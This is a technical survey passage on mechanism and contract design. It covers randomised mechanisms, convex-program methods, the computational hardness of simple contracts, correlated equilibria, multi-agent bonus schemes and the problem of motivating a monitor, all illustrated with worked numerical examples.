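The best mechanism may contain no lotteries even when a proof uses them. For a problem with only moral hazard, Kadan and colleagues show that the principal doesn't need lotteries if the agent is risk-averse over rewards, his utility from rewards is separate from his cost of effort, and the available rewards form a convex set. They also assume that the principal is not risk-loving and that whenever she can reduce the agent's utility to a given level, she can do so in a way that saves her money.

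A firm either promotes an employee or does not, so the set of possible rewards is not convex. The following numbers fit an example from Kadan and colleagues. A success is worth 100 to the firm, a promotion costs the firm 100 and is worth 40 to the employee, and effort that succeeds with probability a costs him 50a². If the firm promotes him after a success with probability ρ, he chooses a = 0.4ρ, and the firm's expected profit is 100 × 0.4ρ × (1 − ρ). This is zero if the firm always or never promotes him after a success, and 10 if it does so half the time. Kadan and colleagues consider it "not unusual" for the best mechanism to require randomisation.

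There may be more than one best mechanism, but the choice between them seldom matters. In *Uniqueness of Solutions to Principal-Agent Problems*, Swinkels and Chade assume that the agent's utility is separable in a certain way. They show that for almost every probability distribution over finitely many types, all the best mechanisms give each type the same payoff and give the principal the same payoff when she faces that type.

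### One option for each recommendation

Knowing that a best mechanism exists does not help the principal find it. Gan and colleagues give a method that needs no grid. The agent still has finitely many types and decisions, but the principal's option x can be any point in a closed convex set X. A schedule of payments for three results, for example, is a point in three dimensions. They assume that the agent's utility is *affine* in x, meaning that it has the form

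u(x, d, t) = α·x + β,

where α and β depend only on his decision d and his type t, and α·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. The principal's utility v must be concave in x, so that she likes the average of two options at least as much as a coin toss between them. The agent sees x before he acts.

Payments to a risk-neutral agent fit these assumptions. If an action costs him 1 and leads to the second or third result with equal probability, his expected utility is half the sum of those two payments, minus 1. Some risk-averse agents fit too, if x lists the utility from each payment instead of the payment itself. When the agent's utility from a payment c is √c, giving him utility u costs the principal u², so his utility is affine in x and hers is concave. This works if all types value money alike and the agent's utility from money is separate from his cost of effort. In information design,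 x can be the agent's belief about the world. The method also allows the extra requirement that his possible beliefs average to the prior.

A mechanism could randomise over infinitely many options, but Gan and colleagues prove that the principal needs only one option for each combination of reported type and recommended decision. They call this the *succinct revelation principle*. The mechanism may still randomise over recommendations, but the reported type and the recommendation drawn determine the option.

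Suppose that after some report, a mechanism recommends the same decision alongside several different options. The proof replaces these options with their average, weighted by their probabilities, and gives that average their combined probability. The average belongs to X because X is convex. An honest and obedient agent expects the same utility as before because his utility is affine, and he still has no reason to disobey. The principal does at least as well because her utility is concave.

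A dishonest agent can only lose from the change. Suppose a skilled worker always succeeds if he works, at a cost of 1, and an unskilled worker who works succeeds half the time, at a cost of 2. An idle worker never succeeds, and the principal pays only for success. She can offer anyone who claims to be skilled either a coin toss between contracts that pay 2 and 6 or a single contract that pays 4.

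| | Contract pays 2 | Contract pays 6 | Coin toss | Contract pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unskilled worker posing as skilled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The skilled worker works under every contract, and the principal pays him 4 on average whether or not she tosses the coin, so he doesn't care which she does. The unskilled worker stays idle when the contract pays 2 and works when it pays 6. The coin toss benefits him only because he can adjust his effort after seeing the contract.

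The argument fails for a discrete set of options because an average may not be available. Under the owner's best plan with visible budgets, a project reported as good got a large budget with probability 2/3 and no budget otherwise. Suppose that even without a budget the manager slightly prefers looking after the project to neglecting it, so that "apply" is the only recommendation he would follow with either budget. The average of the two budgets is two-thirds of a large one, which the owner can't offer. If she could attach only one budget to each report and recommendation, she would do best to give every project a small budget, and her expected payoff would fall from 3.83 to 2.5.

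Concealing the budget makes the set of options convex. If the manager acts without seeing the budget, the owner can treat a lottery over budgets as her option x. The average of two such lotteries is also a lottery over budgets, and the manager's expected utility is affine in the probabilities. The theorem therefore applies, and the owner's best plan with concealed budgets uses a single lottery for projects reported as good.

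### Replacing options by expected options

The principal now has to choose a probability π(d | t) and an option x(d, t) for each reported type and recommended decision. She maximises

Σₜ p(t) Σ π(d | t) v(x(d, t), d, t)

subject to

Σ π(d | t) u(x(d, t), d, t) ≥ Σ π(d | r) max u(x(d, r), d′, t) for every true type t and report r.

The sums without a subscript run over d, and the maximum is over every decision d′ that a liar might take. This program is small, but it multiplies probabilities by options, so it isn't convex. For example, a plan that pays 0 with probability 1 and a plan that pays 10 with probability 0 both cost nothing. Averaging their probabilities and payments separately gives a payment of 5 with probability 1/2, which costs 2.5.

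Gan and colleagues define a new unknown, z(d, t) = π(d | t) x(d, t), much as Myerson replaced the price in a sale with the expected payment. In the example just given, z is 0 in both plans and in their average. The other parts of the program then behave well:

- The agent's term πu becomes α·z + βπ, which is linear in z and π.
- The principal's term becomes πv(z/π), which is concave whenever v is.
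- A liar's payoff is the largest of several linear functions, so it is convex. Requiring it to be no more than the honest agent's linear payoff gives a convex set.
- The pairs (π, πx) that can arise from a probability π and an option x in X form a convex set too.

The result is a convex program. After solving it, the principal divides z by π to recover the option. In the example with three actions and three results, the program has 12 unknowns (a probability and three expected payments for each action), compared with 1,536 in the finite version. Solution time grows only as a fixed power of the numbers of types, decisions and dimensions (*polynomial time*).

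Two years earlier, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, had found a polynomial-time method for contracts between a principal and a risk-neutral agent with a hidden type. They considered a similar substitution but thought it would not work, because the probabilities in their problem also appear in terms without payments, multiplying the cost of an action. Gan and colleagues solved this problem by keeping both π and z as unknowns.

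Without the substitution, Castiglioni and colleagues had to work with a finite but enormous list of candidate contracts. Their linear program has an unknown for each candidate but few constraints, so its dual has few unknowns and very many constraints. They solved the dual with the *ellipsoid method*, which needs only a routine for finding a constraint that a proposed solution violates, rather than a full list of constraints. Gan and colleagues consider that method too slow in practice.

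### Prizes that are almost never paid

If X is bounded, the convex program always has a best solution, but it may not have one if payments can be arbitrarily large. The principal can pay 1/π with probability π, which keeps the expected payment z at 1 however small π is. In the limit, π is zero but z is still 1, which would mean an expected payment of 1 from an event that never happens. Gan and colleagues call a problem *irregular* if the program approaches its best value only at such limits.

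Castiglioni and colleagues constructed an example with three equally likely types of agent. Each action leads to one result for certain, and the principal cannot fine the agent. The four possible results are A, B, C and D.

| Result | Worth to the principal | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Types 1 and 2, at no cost |
| B | 0.75 | Type 2 at no cost, type 3 at a cost of 0.25 |
| C | 0 | Types 1 and 3, at no cost |
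| D | 0 | Type 2, at no cost |

The principal would like types 1 and 2 to produce A without pay and type 3 to produce B for a payment of 0.25. But type 2 could then claim to be type 3, produce B at no cost and keep the 0.25. To keep type 2 honest, she has to give it an expected payment of 0.25. If she pays it for producing A, type 1 will claim to be type 2 and collect the same payment. If she always pays types 1 and 2 0.25 each, her expected payoff is 2/3, the same as if she paid nothing and gave up type 3's output.

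The principal can do better by paying type 2 for the worthless result D, which neither of the other types can produce. With probability δ, she offers anyone who reports being type 2 a contract that pays 1/(4δ) for D. Otherwise she pays nothing, and type 2 is indifferent and produces A. Type 2's expected payment is exactly 0.25, and the principal loses a useful result only with probability δ.

| Probability of offering the prize | Prize for D | Principal's expected payoff |
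|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.717 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.747 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 0.7497 |

The principal's payoff is 3/4 − δ/3, so she always gains by making the prize larger and rarer. But if she never offers it, type 2 has no reason to be honest. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no mechanism reaches 3/4. An earlier version of their paper wrongly claimed that a best menu always exists.

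A principal who accepts slightly less than the best value can still find a mechanism in polynomial time. Gan and colleagues first solve the program with its limit points included. If the solution has a positive expected payment for a decision with probability zero, they look for another mechanism that satisfies the same constraints and recommends that decision as often as possible. They then mix the two, giving the second a small weight. The mixture satisfies the constraints because the program is convex, and the decision now has a positive probability, so the principal can divide z by π. They repeat this for any other such payment, at most once for each combination of type and decision.

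In the example, the solution that includes limit points has type 2 always produce A, attaches an expected payment of 0.25 to D, and is worth 3/4 to the principal. A mechanism that recommends D to type 2 as often as possible recommends it every time, with a payment of 0.25, and is worth 5/12. If we give the second mechanism a weight of 0.01, type 2 produces D with probability 0.01. The expected payment is still 0.25, so the prize is 0.25/0.01 = 25. The principal expects 0.99 × 3/4 + 0.01 × 5/12 ≈ 0.747, which matches the third row of the table.

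Gan and colleagues expect irregular problems to be uncommon. The example depends on a principal who can pay any sum and an agent who values a 0.1% chance of 250 as highly as 0.25 for certain. A limit on the principal's wealth would bound the set of contracts, so a best one would exist. Risk aversion also makes rare prizes unattractive. If the agent's utility from a payment c were √c, a prize paid with probability δ would have to be 1/(16δ²) to give him an expected utility of 0.25. The prize would cost the principal 1/(16δ) on average, which is 0.625 when δ is 0.1 and 62.5 when δ is 0.001.

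## What is lost by using simpler contracts

The convex program in the last section finds the best mechanism quickly, but that mechanism may be a set of lotteries over contracts. Most employers would rather announce one pay scheme or let people choose from a short list. Computer scientists have worked out what a principal loses by using simpler schemes, and found that these are usually harder to optimise.

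### From one contract to a menu of lotteries

A principal who faces one agent with a hidden type can use schemes of three kinds:

- A *single contract* sets one payment for each result and applies to everyone.
- A *menu of fixed contracts* has one contract for each type the agent might report.
- A *menu of lotteries* has a lottery over contracts for each report. The principal draws a contract and shows it to the agent before he acts.

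*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) gives an example that shows the differences. A worker can be idle, which brings the principal nothing, or choose one of three actions. The easy action takes 1 unit of effort and brings her 10. The middling action takes 3 units and brings her 10 or 30 with equal probability. The hard action takes 10 units and always brings her 30. The worker is equally likely to be quick, with a cost of 1 per unit of effort, or slow, with a cost of 4. The principal cannot fine the worker.

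The menu from Alon and her co-authors pays a worker who says he is quick 14 for a result of 30, and one who says he is slow 4 for a result of 10. A quick worker takes the hard action and gains 4, but would gain only 3 if he claimed to be slow. A slow worker takes the easy action and breaks even. The principal keeps 16 from the quick worker and 6 from the slow one, an average of 11. The best scheme of each other kind can be calculated from the same numbers. A *linear contract*, the simplest single contract, pays the agent a fixed share of the result's value.

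| Scheme | Quick worker | Slow worker | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear contract | 40% of the result; middling action | 40% of the result; easy action | 9 |
| Single contract | 4 for 10, 8 for 30; middling action | 4 for 10, 8 for 30; easy action | 10 |
| Menu of fixed contracts | 14 for 30; hard action | 4 for 10; easy action | 11 |
| Menu of lotteries | 14 for 30; hard action | 4 for 10, plus 20 for 30 one time in seven; easy or middling action | 11.14 |
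| Principal knows the type but not the effort | 6 for 30; middling action | 4 for 10, 20 for 30; middling action | 12.5 |

The lottery helps because the fixed menu gives the quick worker more reason to be honest than he needs. When the slow worker draws the better contract, he takes the middling action and the principal keeps 8 instead of 6. A quick worker who posed as slow would gain 10 from that contract and 3 from the other. At the lottery's odds, this averages 4, exactly what he gets from honesty. If the principal always offered slow workers the better contract, she would have to raise the quick worker's pay to keep him honest.

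### Why the richest class is the easiest

As the last section showed, a principal can find a nearly optimal menu of lotteries in polynomial time. Finding a nearly optimal contract in either of the two simpler classes is much harder. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large family of other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a town who are all strangers to each other. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A problem is *APX-hard* if it is NP-hard even to guarantee some fixed percentage of the best possible value, perhaps 99%.

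*Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) proved that finding the best single contract and finding the best menu of fixed contracts are both APX-hard, even if the agent has only five actions. Castiglioni and colleagues strengthened the result for fixed menus in 2022, showing that it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the best value, however small, even with only four possible results.

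Without lotteries, the principal's payoff can dip between two contracts because the agent jumps from one action to another. In the example, a contract that pays the quick worker 6 for a result of 30 leads him to take the middling action, and the principal keeps 17. If it pays 14, he takes the hard action and she keeps 16. The average of the two contracts pays 10, but he still takes the middling action, so she keeps only 15. A search that improves a contract in small steps can therefore get stuck on the wrong side of the dip. With lotteries, she can toss a coin between the original contracts and get 16.5 on average, so the dip disappears.

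Without lotteries, the principal has to choose an action for each type. A linear program then finds the best payments for those actions, or shows that no payments would work. But 20 types with five actions each allow 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, and each needs its own linear program.

Castiglioni and his co-authors proved that there is no shortcut through the long list of combinations, on the usual assumption about NP-hard problems. They did this by turning the puzzle about strangers into a contract problem. Each person in the town becomes a type of agent, and all types are equally likely. The principal can earn a good profit from a type only with a contract suited to it. But the types that stand for that person's acquaintances can take the same contract and choose actions that earn her much less. She can therefore earn a good profit from every type in a group only if the people they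 stand for are all strangers to each other. Anyone who could find a nearly optimal menu could use it to work out how large such a group can be.

The same contrast appears without hidden actions. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) studies a coordinator who chooses an outcome from people's reported preferences and cannot use payments. Finding the best non-random rule is NP-hard with just two people, but the best random rule can be found by solving a linear program. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026), a note written in 2015, points out that the non-random problem is already hard when only one person reports. The non-random problem is the same program with the added requirement that every probability be 0 or 1. Payments can remove the difficulty if the money may leave the group. Conitzer left open whether a fast method exists when the payments must balance exactly, and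 noted that many real applications would not accept a random rule.

### Cases that stay easy

The principal can find the best menu of fixed contracts in polynomial time if there are only two possible results, or if the number of types is small and fixed. She can find the best single contract in polynomial time if either the number of types or the number of results is small and fixed. With four results and no limit on the number of types, the best single contract is therefore easier to find than the best fixed menu. A single contract is a list of four payments, whereas a menu needs such a list for every type.

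Alon and her co-authors found another easy case, in which types differ only in the cost of a unit of effort. One number then describes each type, as in the example. They proved that under any incentive-compatible menu, a type with a lower cost works at least as hard as a type with a higher one. This rules out most combinations. With 20 types and five actions, only 10,626 of the 95 trillion remain, so the principal can check them all. The method is fast as long as the number of actions is small and fixed.

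She still has to check the orderly combinations, because some are impossible. In the example, no payments can persuade both workers to take the middling action. Suppose the quick worker switched to the hard action and the slow one to the easy action, and each tossed a coin to decide whether to claim to be quick or slow. Together they would produce the same mixture of results and collect the same pay on average, but their efforts would cost 14 instead of 15, so at least one of them would gain by switching.

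Contract design is as hard when types differ in only one number, their cost of effort, as it is in general. Auction problems, by contrast, are often easy when one number describes each bidder. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this by converting any contract problem with K types and n actions into a one-number problem with K + 1 types and Kn + 1 actions. Every agent can now take the actions that used to belong to other types, but the costs and probabilities grow or shrink so steeply that the principal can still recover a good contract for the original problem. The reduction doesn't contradict Alon's result, because the number of actions in the converted problem grows with the number of types.

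*Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025), which *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) lists among the current results, gives a polynomial-time method that comes within any fixed amount of the best profit. This only partly gets around the hardness results, which concern percentages of the best profit. If the best profit is only 0.02, a contract within 0.01 of it can still miss half of it.

### Patrols and ratings

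In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds to it. For example, a security service can choose how often to patrol each site, knowing that a thief will watch the patrols before he picks a target. The leader's best strategy is easy to compute if she knows the follower's type, but otherwise finding the best single strategy for all types is APX-hard. Gan and colleagues credit this result to a 2006 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm.

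Gan and his co-authors settled the computational complexity of the other two levels. Suppose the leader asks the follower for his type and has one fixed set of patrol frequencies for each answer. With T types, guaranteeing much more than 1/T of the best value is NP-hard. If her payoffs are never negative, she can get 1/T of it by choosing the best strategy against one well-chosen type and ignoring the rest. But if she draws the frequencies from a lottery and shows them to the follower before he acts, she can find the best plan in polynomial time. Patrols are random at every level, so the problem becomes easy only when she adds a lottery whose result the follower sees in time to respond.

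Persuasion mostly follows the same pattern. Suppose a rating agency wants to influence an investor who may be cautious or bold, and only the investor knows which. If the agency publishes one scale for both types, it must consider how each would respond to every grade, and finding the best scale is APX-hard. If it can ask the investor's type and tailor its report to the answer, it can find the best reports in polynomial time.

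The exception is the middle level, which is trivial in persuasion. The principal chooses the agent's possible beliefs, which must average to the prior. If she can attach only one belief to each reported type, that belief must be the prior, so she tells him nothing.

### How much a simple contract can cost

Without hidden types, the best contract can earn the principal up to about n times as much as the best linear one, where n is the number of actions. According to Dütting and colleagues, the gap is that large only if there are many actions and the rewards and costs both vary widely. In their example from section 2, with results worth 0, 1 and 7, the best linear contract earns 3 and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5.

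*The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) measures how much menus and lotteries add when types are hidden. The table combines its bounds with the others. Each ratio is for the worst case, up to a constant factor.

| Simpler scheme | Compared with | Setting | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear contract | Best contract | Known type | n |
| Linear contract | The whole surplus | T equally likely types with the same costs | n log T |
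| Single contract | Menu of fixed contracts | Three types | At least n |
| Single contract | Menu of fixed contracts | Types differ only in cost of effort | n |
| Menu of fixed contracts | Menu of lotteries | About as many actions as types | At least T |

The third row comes from a problem in which the principal can motivate one type profitably only by paying for a worthless result. A second type can produce that result without effort, so a single contract that pays for it also pays the second type for nothing. A menu avoids this by offering the second type a separate contract, which pays for a result that only the second type can produce.

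I would not read these ratios as forecasts. In the three-type problem, each of the two types that matter has at least 12 levels of effort, and their combined probability is less than 1 in 10²⁵. The third type, which covers everyone else, never produces anything and is included to stop the principal from paying for failure. In the example with the quick and slow workers, the principal gets 81% of the best possible payoff from a linear contract and 90% from a single contract.

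Lotteries can be useful even to a principal who pays only commissions. Everyone offered a menu of fixed commissions picks the highest, so the menu is no better than a single commission, but a menu of lotteries over commissions can be. The following numbers fit an example from the 2023 paper. One agent can produce 4 at a cost of 3.6 or do nothing. Another, equally likely, produces 0.5 for free or 1 at a cost of 0.25. The best single commission earns the principal 0.25 on average. If she instead offers a choice between a certain 50% and a one-in-three chance of 90%, the second agent prefers the certain 50%, the first is willing to take the gamble, and the principal earns 0.32 on average. In some problems the best such menu even includes commissions above 100%, and the principal loses money whenever the agent draws one.

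### Reasons to keep contracts simple

Linear contracts are easy to explain and never pay the agent less for a better result. Optimal contracts can be hard to explain, and Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang point out that they may pay less for a better result, pay more than a result is worth, and change sharply when the estimated probabilities change slightly. This sensitivity to the estimates matters most in practice, since a principal seldom knows the probabilities well.

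The principal may not know all of the agent's possible actions either. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) cites a result by Gabriel Carroll that linear contracts are robust to this kind of ignorance. The example from section 2 shows why. If the principal pays half of every result, the agent can get 1 from the hardest action she knows about. He would switch to an unknown action only if it gave him at least 1, in which case her half would also be worth at least 1. The best contract for the known actions pays 3 for a result of 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves him 0.5. He would then switch to an unknown free action that produced 7 slightly more than one time in six, and she would keep only about 0.67. Paying half of every result lowers her expected profit from 3.5 to 3 if he takes the known action, but gives her a better guarantee.

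Lotteries add their own problems. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who can pay to inspect the agent's work. If she inspects at random, the contracts that come close to the best value involve extremely large payments with vanishingly small probability, like the rare prizes in the last section. The paper dismisses these contracts as impractical.

It is less clear whether menus are practical. Castiglioni and his co-authors argued in 2022 that a company could naturally let its salespeople choose among several pay schemes. The 2024 paper on cost of effort quotes Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis, who found that the construction management literature suggests firms do not use menus. Most building contracts either fix a price or reimburse the builder's costs and add a fee.

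The 2024 paper shows that the principal loses nothing by using a single contract instead of a menu of fixed contracts if types differ only in their cost of effort and two conditions hold. She must be able to fine the agent, and no action may have the same probabilities of results as a weighted combination of the others. She can then compute the contract in polynomial time. The example with the quick and slow workers breaks both conditions, since she cannot fine them and the middling action gives the same probabilities of results as a coin toss between the easy and the hard one.

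## Several agents: private recommendations and the choice of equilibrium

The last two sections dealt with a single agent, but Myerson's principal may have any number of them. Her linear program then contains the incentive constraints of every agent. For agent i, they require, as in section 3, that

Uᵢ(obey, tᵢ | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(δᵢ, rᵢ | tᵢ)

for every true type tᵢ, report rᵢ and rule δᵢ for reacting to recommendations. The left side is what the agent expects from honesty and obedience, and the right side is what he expects from cheating.

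Each inequality covers the case where one agent cheats while all the others stay honest and obedient. This keeps the program linear, because the constraints would otherwise multiply the unknowns in π by the other agents' probabilities of cheating. But it also means the constraints don't prevent two agents from cheating together, or all of them from playing some other equilibrium.

### Two managers and one laboratory

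Private recommendations can improve the outcome even when the principal controls nothing else. Myerson showed this with an abstract game adapted from one of Aumann's. Its payoffs fit a situation in which two managers want the same laboratory in the same week, and each can insist or give way.

| | Second manager gives way | Second manager insists |
|---|---|---|
| First manager insists | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
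| First manager gives way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one manager insists and the other gives way. In the third, each manager secretly tosses his own coin, so all four outcomes are equally likely and each manager's expected payoff is 2.5. Both would get more than 2.5 if both gave way, but a manager who expects the other to give way prefers to insist.

The managers can raise their expected payoff to 3 by tossing a coin in public to decide who gets the laboratory. Neither wants to go against the result, because a manager who insists on the laboratory when the other also insists gets nothing.

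A mediator can do better still. She picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one manager gives way, each with probability 1/3, and tells each manager only his own recommendation. If the first manager hears "insist", he knows that the other will give way, so he obeys and gets 5. If he hears "give way", the other manager is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. He expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 from obeying and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 from insisting, so he has no reason to disobey. The second manager is in the same position. Each expects (5 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 3.33.

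The plan works only if the mediator keeps each manager's recommendation private. A manager who knew that both had been told to give way would insist instead and get 5. The mediator can sometimes get both to give way only because each fears that the other may insist.

No plan of this kind gives the two managers an average expected payoff above 3.33. Let B be the probability that both give way, and let A and C be the probabilities that only the second or only the first does. The first manager will obey the recommendation "give way" only if 4B + C ≥ 5B, so C is at least B. Likewise, A is at least B. Since the probabilities sum to at most 1, B cannot exceed 1/3, even if the owner cares only about having both managers give way. The managers' payoffs add up to 8 when both give way, 6 when one does and 0 when neither does, so their expected total is at most 6 + 2B, which is at most 6.67.

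A *correlated equilibrium* is any plan of this kind that the players want to follow. If μ(d) is the probability that the mediator picks the list of actions d, the plan must satisfy

Σ μ(d) [uᵢ(d) − uᵢ(d₋ᵢ, eᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every recommendation dᵢ and every other action eᵢ, where the sum runs over the other players' actions. This is Myerson's incentive constraint when nobody has a type to report and the principal has no decision of her own. The laboratory game needs only four such inequalities, so finding its best correlated equilibrium is a small linear program. Searching for the best Nash equilibrium is harder in general, because players who randomise independently have their probabilities multiplied together.

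Aumann's original definition allowed a mediator to send any kind of signal. By the revelation principle, the mediator only needs to recommend actions. Forges and colleagues point out that many textbooks include this fact, but neither Aumann's 1974 article nor Myerson's 1982 article states it.

### When the players also have private information

If the players have types as well as actions, the mediator asks each player for his type and then recommends an action to each. A plan under which everyone is honest and obedient is a *communication equilibrium*, an idea Forges and Myerson each developed in 1986. The mediator enforces nothing, so a report affects payoffs only by changing what she tells the other players. A player may therefore lie to influence what the others do, and then disobey his own recommendation to take advantage of their actions.

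A mediator cannot always help. In section 3, an owner who could not make binding promises learned nothing from a manager who wanted the large budget whatever the project was like. Passing the manager's report through a mediator would not change this, because the owner would never obey a recommendation to give nothing. The mediator could vary only the probability of a large budget, and the manager would always send the report that raised that probability, so the owner's payoff would stay at 2.5.

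### How fast the program grows

In principle, the same linear program works for a pair of managers or a whole company, but its size grows quickly with the number of agents. The program has one unknown for each combination of a principal's decision, a list of agents' decisions and a list of types. With three budgets, and two types and two actions for each agent, that makes 3 × 4ⁿ unknowns for n agents.

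| Agents | Unknowns | Incentive inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 28 |
| 5 | 3,072 | 70 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 140 |
| 20 | About 3.3 trillion | 280 |

The inequalities grow slowly because each of them lets only one agent cheat. However, each one may involve a large share of the unknowns.

Whether this growth counts as a failure depends on how the problem is described to the computer. If the principal has to list every agent's payoff for every combination of decisions and types, the list is as long as the program, and solving the program takes only moderately longer than reading the list. But nobody would describe a team of 20 that way. The principal would give a short rule, such as "the project succeeds if anyone finds the fault", and a program with trillions of unknowns is useless for a problem with such a short description.

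### Which teams are easy to pay

Computer scientists have therefore looked for short descriptions that allow a fast solution. Much of their work uses a simple model without types. A project either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the principal, or fails, and each agent either works, at a known cost, or shirks. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so she promises each agent a bonus for success.

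An agent works if his bonus, multiplied by the amount his effort adds to the probability of success, is at least the cost of his effort. How much his effort adds usually depends on who else is working. Suppose each worker has an even chance of finding a fault, the project succeeds if anyone finds it, and effort costs 0.04.

| Workers | Chance of success | What each worker adds | Bonus for each | Principal's expected payoff |
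|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.035 |

Adding the third worker makes success more likely but leaves the principal worse off. He makes the other two less important to success, so she has to double their bonuses as well as pay his. If the workers are identical, she only has to choose how many to employ, but with 30 workers who all differ, she has more than a billion possible teams to compare.

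*Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) shows how well a fast method can do for several kinds of team. The table combines its results with earlier ones.

| How the agents' contributions combine | What a fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Each agent adds a fixed amount | Any chosen percentage of the best payoff below 100 |
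| Agents fall into groups, and only the best few in each group count | The same |
| Only agents who do not duplicate the rest count, like links in a network that close no loop | The same, but the time needed rises steeply as the percentage nears 100 |
| Each agent does one task, and the team uses the best assignment of agents to tasks | Some fixed percentage, but not every percentage below 100 |
| Each agent adds less as the team grows | About 30% |
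| Certain mixtures of substitutes and complements, known as *ultra* functions | Almost nothing for a large team |

The third and fourth rows differ because the bonuses depend on the other agents in different ways. In the network example, the principal never needs to pay for a link that closes a loop. Among the links she does pay for, each adds a fixed amount whatever the others do, so she can work out each bonus separately. In the assignment example, losing one agent may cause a second to take over his task, a third to take over the second's, and so on. An agent's contribution, and therefore his bonus, depends on the whole chain.

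The 30% in the fifth row is a large improvement on the best earlier guarantee, which was 1/258 of the best payoff, or about 0.4%. Both figures assume that the principal can quickly find out which team would be best if each agent charged a given fee. If she can only look up the chance of success for one team at a time, Feldman and colleagues guarantee about 16%.

In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) let each agent choose any combination of many actions. They find that the principal's problem can be hard with only two such agents, even when it is easy with one. The principal has to list the contracts worth considering, search through them, and work out the best equilibrium that each one allows. Any one of these steps can be hard while the other two are easy.

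When actions are complements, for example, it is easy to find the best equilibrium for a given contract. The principal starts by supposing that both agents take every action, then lets each in turn drop any action he would be better off not taking. This leads to the equilibrium with the most effort, which is the best one for her. But the number of contracts worth considering can grow so fast that, assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method guarantees her any fixed percentage of the best payoff. When actions are substitutes, like the links in a network, a small team has few contracts worth considering, and the hard step is choosing among the equilibria.

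### What recommendations add to bonuses

Most of this research assumes that the principal announces fixed bonuses and that the agents play an equilibrium without randomising. Myerson's principal can also send secret, random recommendations, which might earn her more. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, measured the gain when each agent receives a fixed share of the reward. If each action adds less the more actions the agents take, recommendations can multiply the principal's payoff by at most a constant, however many agents she has. If actions are complements, correlated recommendations add nothing. For other rewards the gain can be unlimited, even with four agents who can only work or shirk.

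In *Multi-Agent Contract Design beyond Binary Actions*, Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) let an agent's pay depend on what the principal recommended to everyone, as well as on the result. Such contracts can earn the principal arbitrarily many times more than the best fixed bonuses. There may be no best contract of this kind, as with the rare prizes in section 5, but the principal can get as close as she likes to the upper limit on her payoff. A polynomial-time method finds a contract that comes this close, even when agents have private types, provided that the input lists every combination of the agents' actions.

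Cacciamani and colleagues also measured what the principal loses because team members decide separately. Without private types, she can earn at least as much from n agents as she could from one agent who controlled all their actions and bore n times the cost. With private types, this is no longer guaranteed if she cannot fine the agents.

### Paying someone to watch

Pay that depends on secret recommendations can solve an old problem in the theory of the firm, which is how to motivate a monitor when nobody can see whether he is monitoring. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in final form in 2012) begins with a restaurant. Ann is too busy to check whether the money in the till matches the bills, so she pays Bob to do it every night. If she pays him more for finding a mismatch, or more for finding none, he will report whichever result pays more without counting. A fixed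 wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

Ann solves this by taking some money out of the till on certain nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer she will pay for.

Rahman then replaces the till with a worker, Friday, whom Robinson monitors. Working costs Friday 1, and monitoring costs Robinson 1. Robinson either monitors and sees whether Friday worked, or rests and learns nothing. The principal cannot see what either of them does.

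The principal cannot get Friday to work every day. If Robinson knew that Friday always worked, he would report "worked" without looking, and Friday would then have no reason to work. So she sometimes secretly tells Friday to shirk. Suppose she tells him to work nine days in ten and, independently, asks Robinson to monitor one day in ten. She makes the following payments on days when she asks Robinson to monitor, and pays nobody on other days.

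| What she told Friday | Robinson reports that Friday worked | Robinson reports that Friday shirked |
|---|---|---|
| To work | 1.11 to Robinson, 10 to Friday | Nothing |
| To shirk | Nothing | 10 to Robinson |

If Robinson monitors when asked, his report always matches Friday's instructions, and his expected pay is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If he rests, his expected pay is 1, whether he always says "worked" (0.9 × 1.11) or always says "shirked" (0.1 × 10). Monitoring therefore raises his expected pay by 1, which covers its cost. When Friday hears "work", he has a one-in-ten chance of earning 10, which covers the cost of his effort. The principal can make both strictly prefer to obey by paying slightly more.

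The principal's wage bill is 1.1 a day on average, of which 0.9 goes to Friday. If she tells Friday to work 99 days in 100 and asks Robinson to monitor one day in 100, the bill falls to 1.01, close to the cost of Friday's effort alone. But the largest payments rise from 10 to 100. She can get as close as she likes to having Friday always work and Robinson never monitor, but only if she can make very large payments and the two men don't mind the risk.

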